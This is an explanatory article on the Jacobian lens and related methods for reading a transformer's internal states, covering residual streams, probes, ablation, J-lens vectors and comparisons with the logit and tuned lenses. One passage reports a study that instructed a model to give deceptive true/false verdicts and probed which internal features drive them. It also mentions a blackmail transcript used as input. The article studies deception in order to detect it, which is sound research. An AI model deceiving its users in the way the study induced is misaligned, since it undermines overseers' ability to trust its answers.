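# The Jacobian lens and related attribution methods for finding information shared across a transformer's layers and positions

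## Transformers, residual streams and attribution

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by passing long lists of numbers through a series of computational steps. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to particular words. Much of what a model computes never appears in its text. Some of this hidden information is used in a single later step, such as making a verb agree with its subject, while other information is used in many. The Jacobian lens, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, estimates which words an internal state tends to bring about, immediately or later in the text, to look for concepts that are used in many steps.

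### How a transformer carries information

Almost all such models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a stored entry for that token, and then passes through the model's layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this vector as a communication channel between layers and called it the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

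Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Each computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this, perhaps because space in the stream is limited.

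Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and earlier ones, which determine where the information comes from. A separate pair of matrices determines what the head copies, usually a projection of the source vectors into 64 or 128 dimensions. The head then adds the weighted result to the residual stream at the current position. Because a head gives no weight to later positions, a change at one position can affect only that position and later ones.

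The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by another matrix to produce a vector the same size as the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as having the main role in routing and combining information, and MLPs as having a large role in transforming it and recalling facts.

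After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, a step called normalization, and then multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, could learn little more than which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". More sophisticated predictions have to come from what the layers add to the residual stream.

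### Concepts as directions

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning built into the architecture, because one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a concept such as "this text is in French" by adding some amount of a particular vector to the stream. The inner product of the stream with that vector (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures roughly how much of the vector is there.

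A stream with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, along directions that were not at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes features to interfere with one another. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one gives about 0.31 instead of 0 when only its neighbour is active. If few features are active at once, the errors stay small enough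 for a nonlinear step to filter out.

A high-dimensional space can hold far more features with little interference than a plane can. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to recover each one with a linear readout. The proof shows what is possible, but Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They note that a neuron can come to respond to several unrelated things even when there is enough room to represent them separately, and that some concepts take curved or multi-dimensional forms that no single direction captures.

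If each internal vector, or activation, is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, researchers can try to learn that set by training a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero number, multiplied by that number. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total size of the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. An SAE feature is one of these learned directions, together with how active it is on a given text. People usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. These names are guesses, and a second training run on the same model may yield somewhat different features.

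### Gradients and the Jacobian

Estimating how a direction affects the output requires derivatives. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each of its inputs changes. When there are several outputs, each has its own gradient, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients.

Take two inputs, x and y, and two outputs, u = xy and v = x + 2y. At the point x = 3, y = 2 the Jacobian is:

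| | change per unit of x | change per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| u = xy | 2 | 3 |
| v = x + 2y | 1 | 2 |

If both inputs rise by 0.1, the Jacobian gives an estimated change of 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 in u and 0.3 in v. These are very close to the true changes of 0.51 and 0.3. If both inputs rise by 3, the estimated change in u is 15, but the true change is 24. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the starting point. At x = 0, y = 0, the top row is all zeros, which suggests that neither input affects u, although moving both to 1 raises u from 0 to 1. A Jacobian describes small changes around one point and misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together.

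In a transformer, the Jacobian measures how each number in the residual stream at one layer and position affects each number at a later layer, at the same position or a later one. If the stream has 4,000 numbers at each position, the Jacobian is a matrix of 16 million rates of change. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can also compute this matrix, and multiplying it by the unembedding gives approximate effects on every token's logit. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, the Jacobian differs from text to text. The Jacobian lens uses an average over many texts.

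### Presence, influence and intervention

A researcher who suspects that a model keeps track of whether a statement is true can most easily check with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict "true" or "false" from the model's activations. If a linear probe does well on new statements, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but the model may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training examples. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. This helps detect an overly flexible probe, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the direction the probe found. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows this problem in a small transformer. Ordinary least-squares probes decoded the target, but along directions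 that failed the intervention test, even with exhaustive data. Probes did much better when their settings were chosen by searching for successful interventions.

Attribution starts from the output instead. The researcher picks a single number to explain, say the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", and computes its gradient with respect to an internal activation. One common recipe compares two texts that differ in the property of interest:

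estimated effect ≈ gradient · (activation on the original text − activation on the altered text)

The main appeal of attribution is that two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection in the network, whereas a direct test takes a fresh run for each connection. But attribution has the weakness shown in the xy example. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can disagree sharply about the same input, and that some gradient-based maps highlight inputs to which the model is insensitive.

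An intervention changes the activation and lets the rest of the computation run. Ablation removes something. To take a direction w out of an activation h, for example, one computes

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves everything at right angles to w untouched. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Patching replaces an activation, or one component of it, with its value from another run. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers a helpful comparison for what is at stake: a readout might be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing the number on a scoreboard does not change who scores next. If editing an activation does change the answer, and in the direction one would predict, the activation is part of the game.

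Interventions can also mislead. A model may have several ways to compute the same answer, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the information. An edit that is too strong may push the network into a state that never occurs naturally, in which case a changed answer reflects only damage to the network. Even an intervention that changes the answer as intended identifies only one cause among possibly many, and it does not explain how later layers use it.

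In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe, gradients and ablation to the same problem. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to give deceptive verdicts on factual statements, and took a truth-detecting probe from earlier research. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common, though chance would give about 2.

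In ablation tests, removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid true-or-false answers, so the flips do not look like damage. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the team built the rankings on half of the statements and ran the ablations on the other half. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", so the ablation biased the model toward "False" rather than making it honest. This was a single task on a single model, but the gradients carried information about influence that the probe's direction lacked.

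*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that, in image models that count objects, probes alone can point to the wrong layer when used to find where the count affects the prediction. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though probes could barely recover the count.

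### What "globally accessible" requires

Every later layer at the same position receives the whole residual stream vector, and attention can carry parts of it to later positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) treats depth and sequence as the two axes along which information can spread. But each component reads the stream through its own weights, and a direction that those weights map to zero has no effect on it. A useful definition of global accessibility therefore has to depend on what later components use, not just what they receive. A representation is globally accessible if many later layers read it, if it reaches computations at many later positions, and if many different tasks draw on it.

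This is a much stricter requirement than decodability, and stricter than causal influence. A marker for "the subject is plural" might be easy to decode, and ablating it might make the model choose the wrong form of the next verb, but it would not meet the requirement if nothing else depended on it. A representation of France would meet it if the model used the same vector to answer questions about France's capital, currency and continent.

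One successful edit cannot establish that a representation is shared. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, says that a claim to have found a concept inside a model should include a way to identify and interpret the representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation serves different contexts and operations. The last is the hardest to supply. It requires applying the same intervention to prompts that call for different operations and showing that each answer changes appropriately. Anthropic argues that if a model stored a separate copy of a country for each kind of question, such an edit would change at most one of the answers. An averaged Jacobian can help identify candidates for this test but cannot replace it, because it is a first-order estimate.

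Much of the vocabulary here comes from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain that Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed. According to the theory, many specialized processors work in parallel and largely in isolation, mostly outside conscious access. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to many other processes to use in report, reasoning and control.

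For a language model, "workspace" means a set of representations that many computations share, and "broadcast" means that many components read the same representation. Experiments are needed to show how far the comparison with the brain holds. Neither word implies that a model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

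## How the Jacobian lens is computed and used

The Jacobian lens uses one matrix to approximate what a transformer does after a given layer. Multiplying an internal vector from that layer by the matrix estimates what the vector tends to contribute at the end of the network, and the model's unembedding turns the result into a ranked list of tokens. Each layer needs its own matrix. Fitting the matrices takes many backward passes but is done only once per model, and they can then be applied to any text.

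### Averaging over texts and positions

Write h_ℓ(t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and suppose someone adds a small vector δ to it. For a small enough δ, the final-layer stream at the same or a later position t′ changes by roughly

change in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)] δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian for one text and one pair of positions. In a sentence about money, more "France" in the stream might make "euro" likelier. In a sentence about languages it might do the same for "French". A Jacobian from a single text therefore mixes the model's general tendency to talk about France with whatever the sentence happens to be doing with France. To isolate the general tendency, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages:

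J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)]

E is the average over texts, source positions t, and target positions t′ at or after t. Anthropic used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled to resemble pretraining text. Because the average includes later positions as well as the current one, a direction can have a large entry for a word that the model will not output until several tokens later.

The published procedure averages over source positions but sums over target positions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to a different architecture called Mamba, defines it the same way and gives every text equal weight. For passages of 128 tokens, the result is 64.5 times the plain average over all pairs of positions. This difference hardly affects the lens's readouts, because the normalization before the unembedding removes constant factors.

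Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, so a full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each dimension of the final stream. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one dimension of the final stream, add up its values at all positions, and backpropagate from the total. Attention never looks ahead, so the gradient at position t contains only effects on t and later positions.
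3. Average the gradient over the source positions. This gives one row of the text's matrix, for all layers at once.
4. Repeat for every dimension, then average the matrices of all the texts, entry by entry.

With 4,000 dimensions and 1,000 texts, this comes to 4 million backward passes, though a GPU can run many of them in parallel. Wang and Reid (2026) report in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that the computation took about three hours for 63 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on at most three current GPUs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of its experiments, Anthropic stops one layer before the end by default, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

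### Reading an activation

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, one multiplies it by the averaged Jacobian and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalization. A case with two dimensions and two tokens, A and B, shows what the extra matrix does. Let the unembedding rows be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), let the averaged Jacobian have rows (0, 1.5) and (1, 1), and let h = (1, 0).

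Decoding h directly, as an older method called the logit lens does, gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first computes

J h = (0 × 1 + 1.5 × 0, 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (0, 1)

and now B wins. If the normalization only rescales the vector to a root-mean-square size of 1, the scores become 0 and 1.41, and the softmax gives B about 80%. In this little network the later layers tend to turn a signal in the first coordinate into one in the second, and direct decoding misses the conversion. The 80% is not a forecast that the next token will be B. It expresses how strongly h leans toward B compared with A, averaged over many contexts and over present and future positions.

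*J-Space* applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" enters the list at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, although "spider" isn't in the prompt and would be an odd continuation of it. At layer 25 the list shifts toward body parts such as "legs" and "claws". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

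### J-lens vectors

The rows of W_U J_ℓ, one for each token in the vocabulary, are the J-lens vectors. In the toy case they are v_A = (0, 1.5) and v_B = (1, 1). Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation, which gives 0 for A and 1 for B, as before. A researcher interested in only one concept can therefore skip the vocabulary list and track a single inner product, or the cosine of the angle between the J-lens vector and the activation.

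The same vectors can be used to steer the model toward a token. Suppose we add the same small vector δ at every position of a text. To first order, the effect on a token's score, summed over all positions and averaged over texts, is the number of positions times v · δ, where v is the token's vector. For a given length of δ, this effect is largest when δ points in the same direction as v. Murphy and Brostow (2026) give this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They hold the scale of the final normalization fixed and absorb its constant weights into the unembedding.

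They also tested the lens on 19 open language models from five families, one of the broader tests of the method from outside Anthropic. Halfway through each network, they added a word's J-lens vector to the residual stream, scaled to the length of a typical activation. In 18 of the models, the word then ranked first among 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the 300 words they tried. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52%, which rose to 98.7% when they made the edit about three quarters of the way through. The vectors also predicted the effects on all the other words reasonably well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.70, against at most 0.04 after they shuffled the words. The vectors therefore promote their tokens even when the edit is far too large to count as infinitesimal. Steering cannot show whether a model itself computes with these directions.

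The lens has one vector for each token and no others, so a concept whose name takes several tokens appears only in pieces. For example, on a transcript about blackmail, the top entries in Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "black" and "ext".

### The J-space and sparse decomposition

A ranked list is a poor inventory of what an activation contains, because near-synonyms, plurals and capitalized variants have similar J-lens vectors and so appear together at the top. Writing the activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors doesn't reliably identify its contents either. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so practically any activation can be written as such a sum, usually in countless ways. Even in the toy case, where h equals v_B − ⅔ v_A exactly, the negative coefficient is little reason to think that h contains a negative amount of the concept A.

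Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and only nonnegative weights. The J-space is the set of all vectors that one can build this way. Despite the name, it is not a subspace. Choosing k J-lens vectors and taking all their nonnegative combinations gives a cone with its tip at the origin, and the J-space is the union of the cones for every possible choice. With k = 1 in the toy case, it consists of just two rays, one along (0, 1.5) and one along (1, 1). The sum of these vectors, (1, 2.5), lies on neither ray, and neither does the negative of either vector, whereas a subspace would contain them all. (The formula in the paper's appendix takes spans, which would let in negative weights, but the accompanying text specifies cones.)

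The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. For h = (1, 0), the closest point is ½ v_B = (0.5, 0.5), and the remainder is (0.5, −0.5). Allowing a second vector doesn't help, because v_A could improve the fit only with a negative weight. The component holds half of the squared length of h in this example, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

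Finding the closest point exactly is out of the question in a real model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens offers about 10^100 ways to choose 25. Anthropic uses an approximate method called gradient pursuit but did not release its code, and Wang and Reid published a version of their own:

1. Start with the whole activation as the part still to explain.
2. Find the J-lens vector, scaled to length 1, that has the largest positive inner product with that part, and add it to the selection.
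3. Recompute the weights of all the selected vectors together, keeping them nonnegative.
4. Subtract the resulting sum from the activation, and repeat with what is left until the selection is full or no inner product is positive.

Step 3 removes the duplicates. Once "football" has accounted for its share of the activation, adding "Football" explains little more. On three open models, Wang and Reid found that 30% to 37% of the eight-word ranked lists contained pairs of entries that differed only in case or number, compared with at most 0.3% of the decompositions. The two methods also selected largely different tokens, so a claim about which concepts are "in" an activation depends partly on the method.

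The method also always returns J-lens vectors, even when they explain little of the activation. In Qwen3.6-27B, 50 vectors accounted for only 4.3% of the variance, yet the method selected its full number of vectors even in layers with no recognizable content. The weights in those layers were tiny, so Wang and Reid counted a concept as present only if its weight was at least 5% of the activation's length.

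The decomposition also assumes that a model represents a concept by adding its J-lens vector v to the stream. The derivative argument doesn't show this; it shows only that v · h measures how far h promotes a token. In the toy case, h promotes B with a score of 1, although h is not a multiple of v_B and half of it lies outside the J-space. Murphy and Brostow make the related point that one can stretch or shear the stream's coordinates at a layer, and compensate in the later weights, without changing anything the network does. The scores v · h stay the same, but the angles between J-lens vectors change, and so does the small set of vectors that best fits an activation. Evidence that J-lens vectors are ingredients of an activation therefore has to come from experiments that edit them.

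The formal definition lets researchers compare two J-spaces, for example before and after adding vectors for longer phrases. Gurnee and colleagues measure the distance from each activation in a sample to each J-space, then take the root-mean-square difference between these distances. By this measure, two J-spaces built from entirely different vectors can be close if they approximate the model's activations equally well.

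Researchers can decompose any direction in the stream this way, not only activations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both a sparse decomposition and a ranked list to describe what a direction disposes a model to say.

### Swapping and clamping

The simplest edits add a multiple of a J-lens vector to the stream or remove the activation's component along it. Replacing one concept with another takes more care, because J-lens vectors overlap. Let v_s be the vector of the source concept and v_t that of the target. A coordinate swap first finds the amounts c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes as close as possible to the activation. It then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone. If V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the matrix that solves this fitting problem), then

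c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c.

Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (1, 1, 0) and h = (3, 1, 5). The third component of both v_s and v_t is zero, so they can account only for the (3, 1, 0) part of h. Since 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0), the coordinates are (2, 1). Swapping them to (1, 2) gives 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0), and adding back the unchanged third component gives h_new = (3, 2, 5).

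Plain inner products would have been misleading for the same activation. They are 3 for the source and 4 for the target, making the target look stronger already, because the inner product with v_t also counts the activation's v_s component. The coordinates correct for this, but they depend on the chosen pair of vectors. If the target vector were (0, 1, 0), the same activation would contain 3 units of the source instead of 2.

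A swap adds (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s) to the activation. The edit is strong where the source concept outweighs the target, is zero where the two are equal, and pushes the activation back toward the source where the target is larger. A swap is gentler than steering at a fixed strength, which adds the same amount whether or not the concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes multiply the exchanged amounts by a strength factor to get a larger effect.

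Clamping uses the same coordinates to block a route through the network. Suppose a researcher adds only the remainder of a concept's vector, and the model's answer changes. The remainder may have acted on the answer directly, or later layers may have used it to work out the concept again and write it along the J-lens vectors. To tell these apart, one records the relevant coordinates in an undisturbed run. In the disturbed run, one then resets them to the recorded values at every layer and position:

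h_clamped = h + V(c_clean − V⁺h)

Suppose the undisturbed activation was (3, 1, 5) and the edit changed it to (3, 2, 9). Clamping resets the first two coordinates, which represent the two concepts, to their original values and leaves the third as edited, giving (3, 1, 9). If an effect of the edit vanishes under the clamp, it must have passed through the two concept coordinates.

### What averaging discards

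The toy matrix could be the average of the Jacobians from two quite different contexts. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) in the first context, and rows (−2, 2) and (1, 1) in the second. The activation h = (1, 0) then raises A by 2 and B by 1 in the first context, but lowers A by 2 and raises B by 1 in the second. The effects on A have opposite signs and average to zero, so only B appears in the lens's output, even though h affects A more strongly than B in both contexts.

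Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turned this into a general account. They show that the size of a direction's effect in the averaged matrix is a product:

size of its effect in one case, on average × agreement across distances × agreement across contexts

Agreement across distances is high if a change at one position affects nearby later tokens and more distant ones in much the same way. This is true of information about a document's topic, whereas the effect of grammatical information can vary from one word to the next. Agreement across contexts is high if the model processes the direction similarly in different texts. Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In the toy case, the average effect size is 2.24 for (1, 0) and 1.83 for (0, 1), but agreement across contexts is only 0.45 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The averaged matrix therefore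 gives more weight to (0, 1), even though its effect in individual contexts is weaker on average.

To test the account, they trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, and varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated, and how often a separate signal reversed its meaning. The main directions of the averaged Jacobian matched the hidden variables, almost always in the order the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that a variable whose meaning flipped half the time would cancel out completely, but it kept a good deal of agreement across contexts, possibly because the transformers learned to undo the flip internally. These are very small models trained on an artificial task, so how much cancels in a large language model still has to be measured.

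Wang and Reid measured the averaged Jacobian across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. Its overall size was 0.46, on a scale where a matrix that passes everything through unchanged has size 1. Readouts at that distance matched the model's top token only 2% of the time, but the same matrix carried "Italy" on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Averaging cancels most of what individual Jacobians do at long range and keeps a few directions they have in common. The method needs this selectivity to find shared concepts, but it also means that a direction can matter a great deal in particular contexts and barely show up in the lens.

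Averaging favors directions regardless of how much of an activation they make up. Ostrow and colleagues prove that these directions can account for an arbitrarily large or small share of the variance. The J-space component's small share in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore compatible with the method but does not follow from the mathematics.

Because the Jacobian lens averages over positions, a direction can get a large J-lens score mainly through its effect on the current token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of position pairs supplied most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or its neighbors, and others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of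 pairs improved its recovery of intermediate concepts. To show that a concept is available across positions, a researcher has to track its effect at those positions separately.

### Beyond small changes

Researchers use the lens well outside the range of small changes. Edits such as swaps are often large, so researchers have to run the rest of the network to see their real effect. The readout is even further outside that range. A linear approximation normally starts with a known output and adds the Jacobian times a small change in the input, but the lens multiplies the Jacobian by the entire activation, without adding the result to a known output. The readout is therefore better understood as a measure of tendencies than as an approximation to the final-layer stream.

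Looking for a firmer justification, Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the later stream from the earlier one. For other distributions, the two can differ widely. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the derivative is 3 at both points, so the average slope is 3, but a line of slope 1 fits both points perfectly. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3-8B, as well as the error from the network's curvature. Both errors shrank toward the last layers, which may explain why readouts from early layers make so little sense.

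### Information with no influence on the output

The lens also misses information that a model represents but does not use. Its matrix contains only effects on the target layer, so a direction with no such effect scores near zero, however strongly it is present in an activation. Wang and Reid asked three models to think of a concept that the prompt described only by its category, and the concept scored no better than comparable words they had not asked for. The models may have failed to think of the concept, or they may have represented it in a form that was not affecting the output, and the lens cannot distinguish between these cases.

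The Jacobian lens misses information held in a form that rarely affects the output in the texts used for fitting. A list of words that the model stores for later recall could be an example, since ordinary passages seldom require recalling one. Anthropic's passages were 128 tokens long, so the average also excludes effects that take longer than that to appear. Wang and Reid describe the blind spot as anything that does not currently influence the next token, which is somewhat too broad because the averaged Jacobian is fixed after fitting and includes effects on later tokens. A concept that has no effect in one prompt can still show up if its direction usually affects the output, which is how "spiders" could appear in the Gemma example without being a likely next word.

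## Comparing the Jacobian lens with other readouts

Researchers had been decoding internal vectors into lists of tokens for six years before Anthropic published the Jacobian lens. The older methods differ from it mainly in the map they apply before the unembedding. One needs no fitting, and another predicts the model's output much better than the Jacobian lens does. The case for the averaged Jacobian therefore depends on whether it recovers concepts that a model works out in intermediate steps but never states.

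### Earlier lenses

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to a vector from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In the notation of the Jacobian lens, it replaces J_ℓ with the identity matrix. The approximation is good near the end of the network, where only a few additions to the residual stream remain. It often fails at earlier layers, because later layers can rotate and mix a concept's direction before it reaches the output.

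On the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first in the Jacobian lens's list in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, *J-Space* found "spider" only after layer 26. Wang and Reid found a starker difference when they told a model to think of a sport without naming it. At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation fragments at about 0.001. The gap depends on the model, though. In Huginn-0125, one of the looped models they studied, the logit lens also picked up the right word, but more weakly than the Jacobian lens did.

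The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced, corrects for the change of coordinates by training. Each layer gets a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ, and training adjusts both until the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. The three readouts are:

logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

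tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens and with less bias. It also helped where the logit lens had failed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

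Averaged Jacobians came from research by Hernandez and colleagues on how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes, such as from a musician to an instrument. They computed the Jacobian of the attribute's representation with respect to the subject's for a handful of examples, and averaged the results. The matrix for "plays instrument", applied to the representation of Miles Davis, yields "trumpet". Each matrix covers only one relation and requires examples of it. The best layer to read from also varies by relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) tested 28 relations and found that layer 17, about halfway through the network, worked best for 15 of them, while the best layers for the rest ranged from 5 to 23. The Jacobian lens also averages Jacobians, but it uses general text instead of examples of one relation, and covers everything the model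 might output instead of a single attribute.

### Recovering known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is neither in the text nor the next word of the answer, so the researchers know in advance what a good readout should contain. Blank and colleagues later built similar sets for open models in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), and most of the examples below are theirs.

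| Set | Example | Unspoken concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | the color of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Multilingual | a Spanish request for the opposite of "grande" | small |
| Association | strangers whisper and hold up their phones when a woman goes shopping | fame |
| Typo | "resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |
| Order of operations | an arithmetic expression with several steps | the result of an earlier step |

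The researchers applied each lens at one chosen position and counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered. To get a single score, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, improving a concept's rank from 10 to 1 raises the score as much as improving it from 100 to 10. Suppose k runs from 1 to 100 and the best ranks of three concepts are 1, 4 and 30. They contribute 1, 0.70 and 0.26, which average to a score of 0.65.

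The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association prompts and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry prompts it recovered almost nothing. These scores measure only recall. A concept found at any depth counts as a success, and the unrelated words around it aren't penalized, though they matter a great deal to someone who doesn't know the answer beforehand.

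The layer-by-layer readouts show how the two older methods fail. On the planet prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onward, and "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some layers.

The tuned lens skips to the answer because its training counts any probability on "Mars" as an error when the next token is "red", as it is on this prompt. Training therefore favors a map that detects early signs of a color and outputs the most likely one. Such a map can rely on anything that correlates with the output, even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose two numbers in the activation, x and y, are always equal in the training texts, but later layers read only x. A trained map can predict the output perfectly from x,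 y, or their average. The derivative is 1 for x and 0 for y, so the Jacobian identifies x as the number the model uses.

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and the lens outperforms the logit lens almost entirely because of its bias b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_ℓ, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts in these layers.

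They then tested whether the lenses' directions affect the model's answers. For each lens, they removed the intermediate concept's vector from the activations and measured the change in the output as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. On multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors. This is partly expected because the method builds its vectors from average effects on the output. Coordinate swaps are a stricter test because a swap succeeds only if the answer changes to the one the new concept implies. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors also succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three sizes of Claude tested.

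The order reverses for next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to see the computation rather than its result. But a bad next-token score doesn't by itself show that a lens reveals the computation, because pure noise would also score badly. Their argument depends on the recovery and intervention results. The tuned lens is the better tool for someone who only wants to know how early a model settles on its output.

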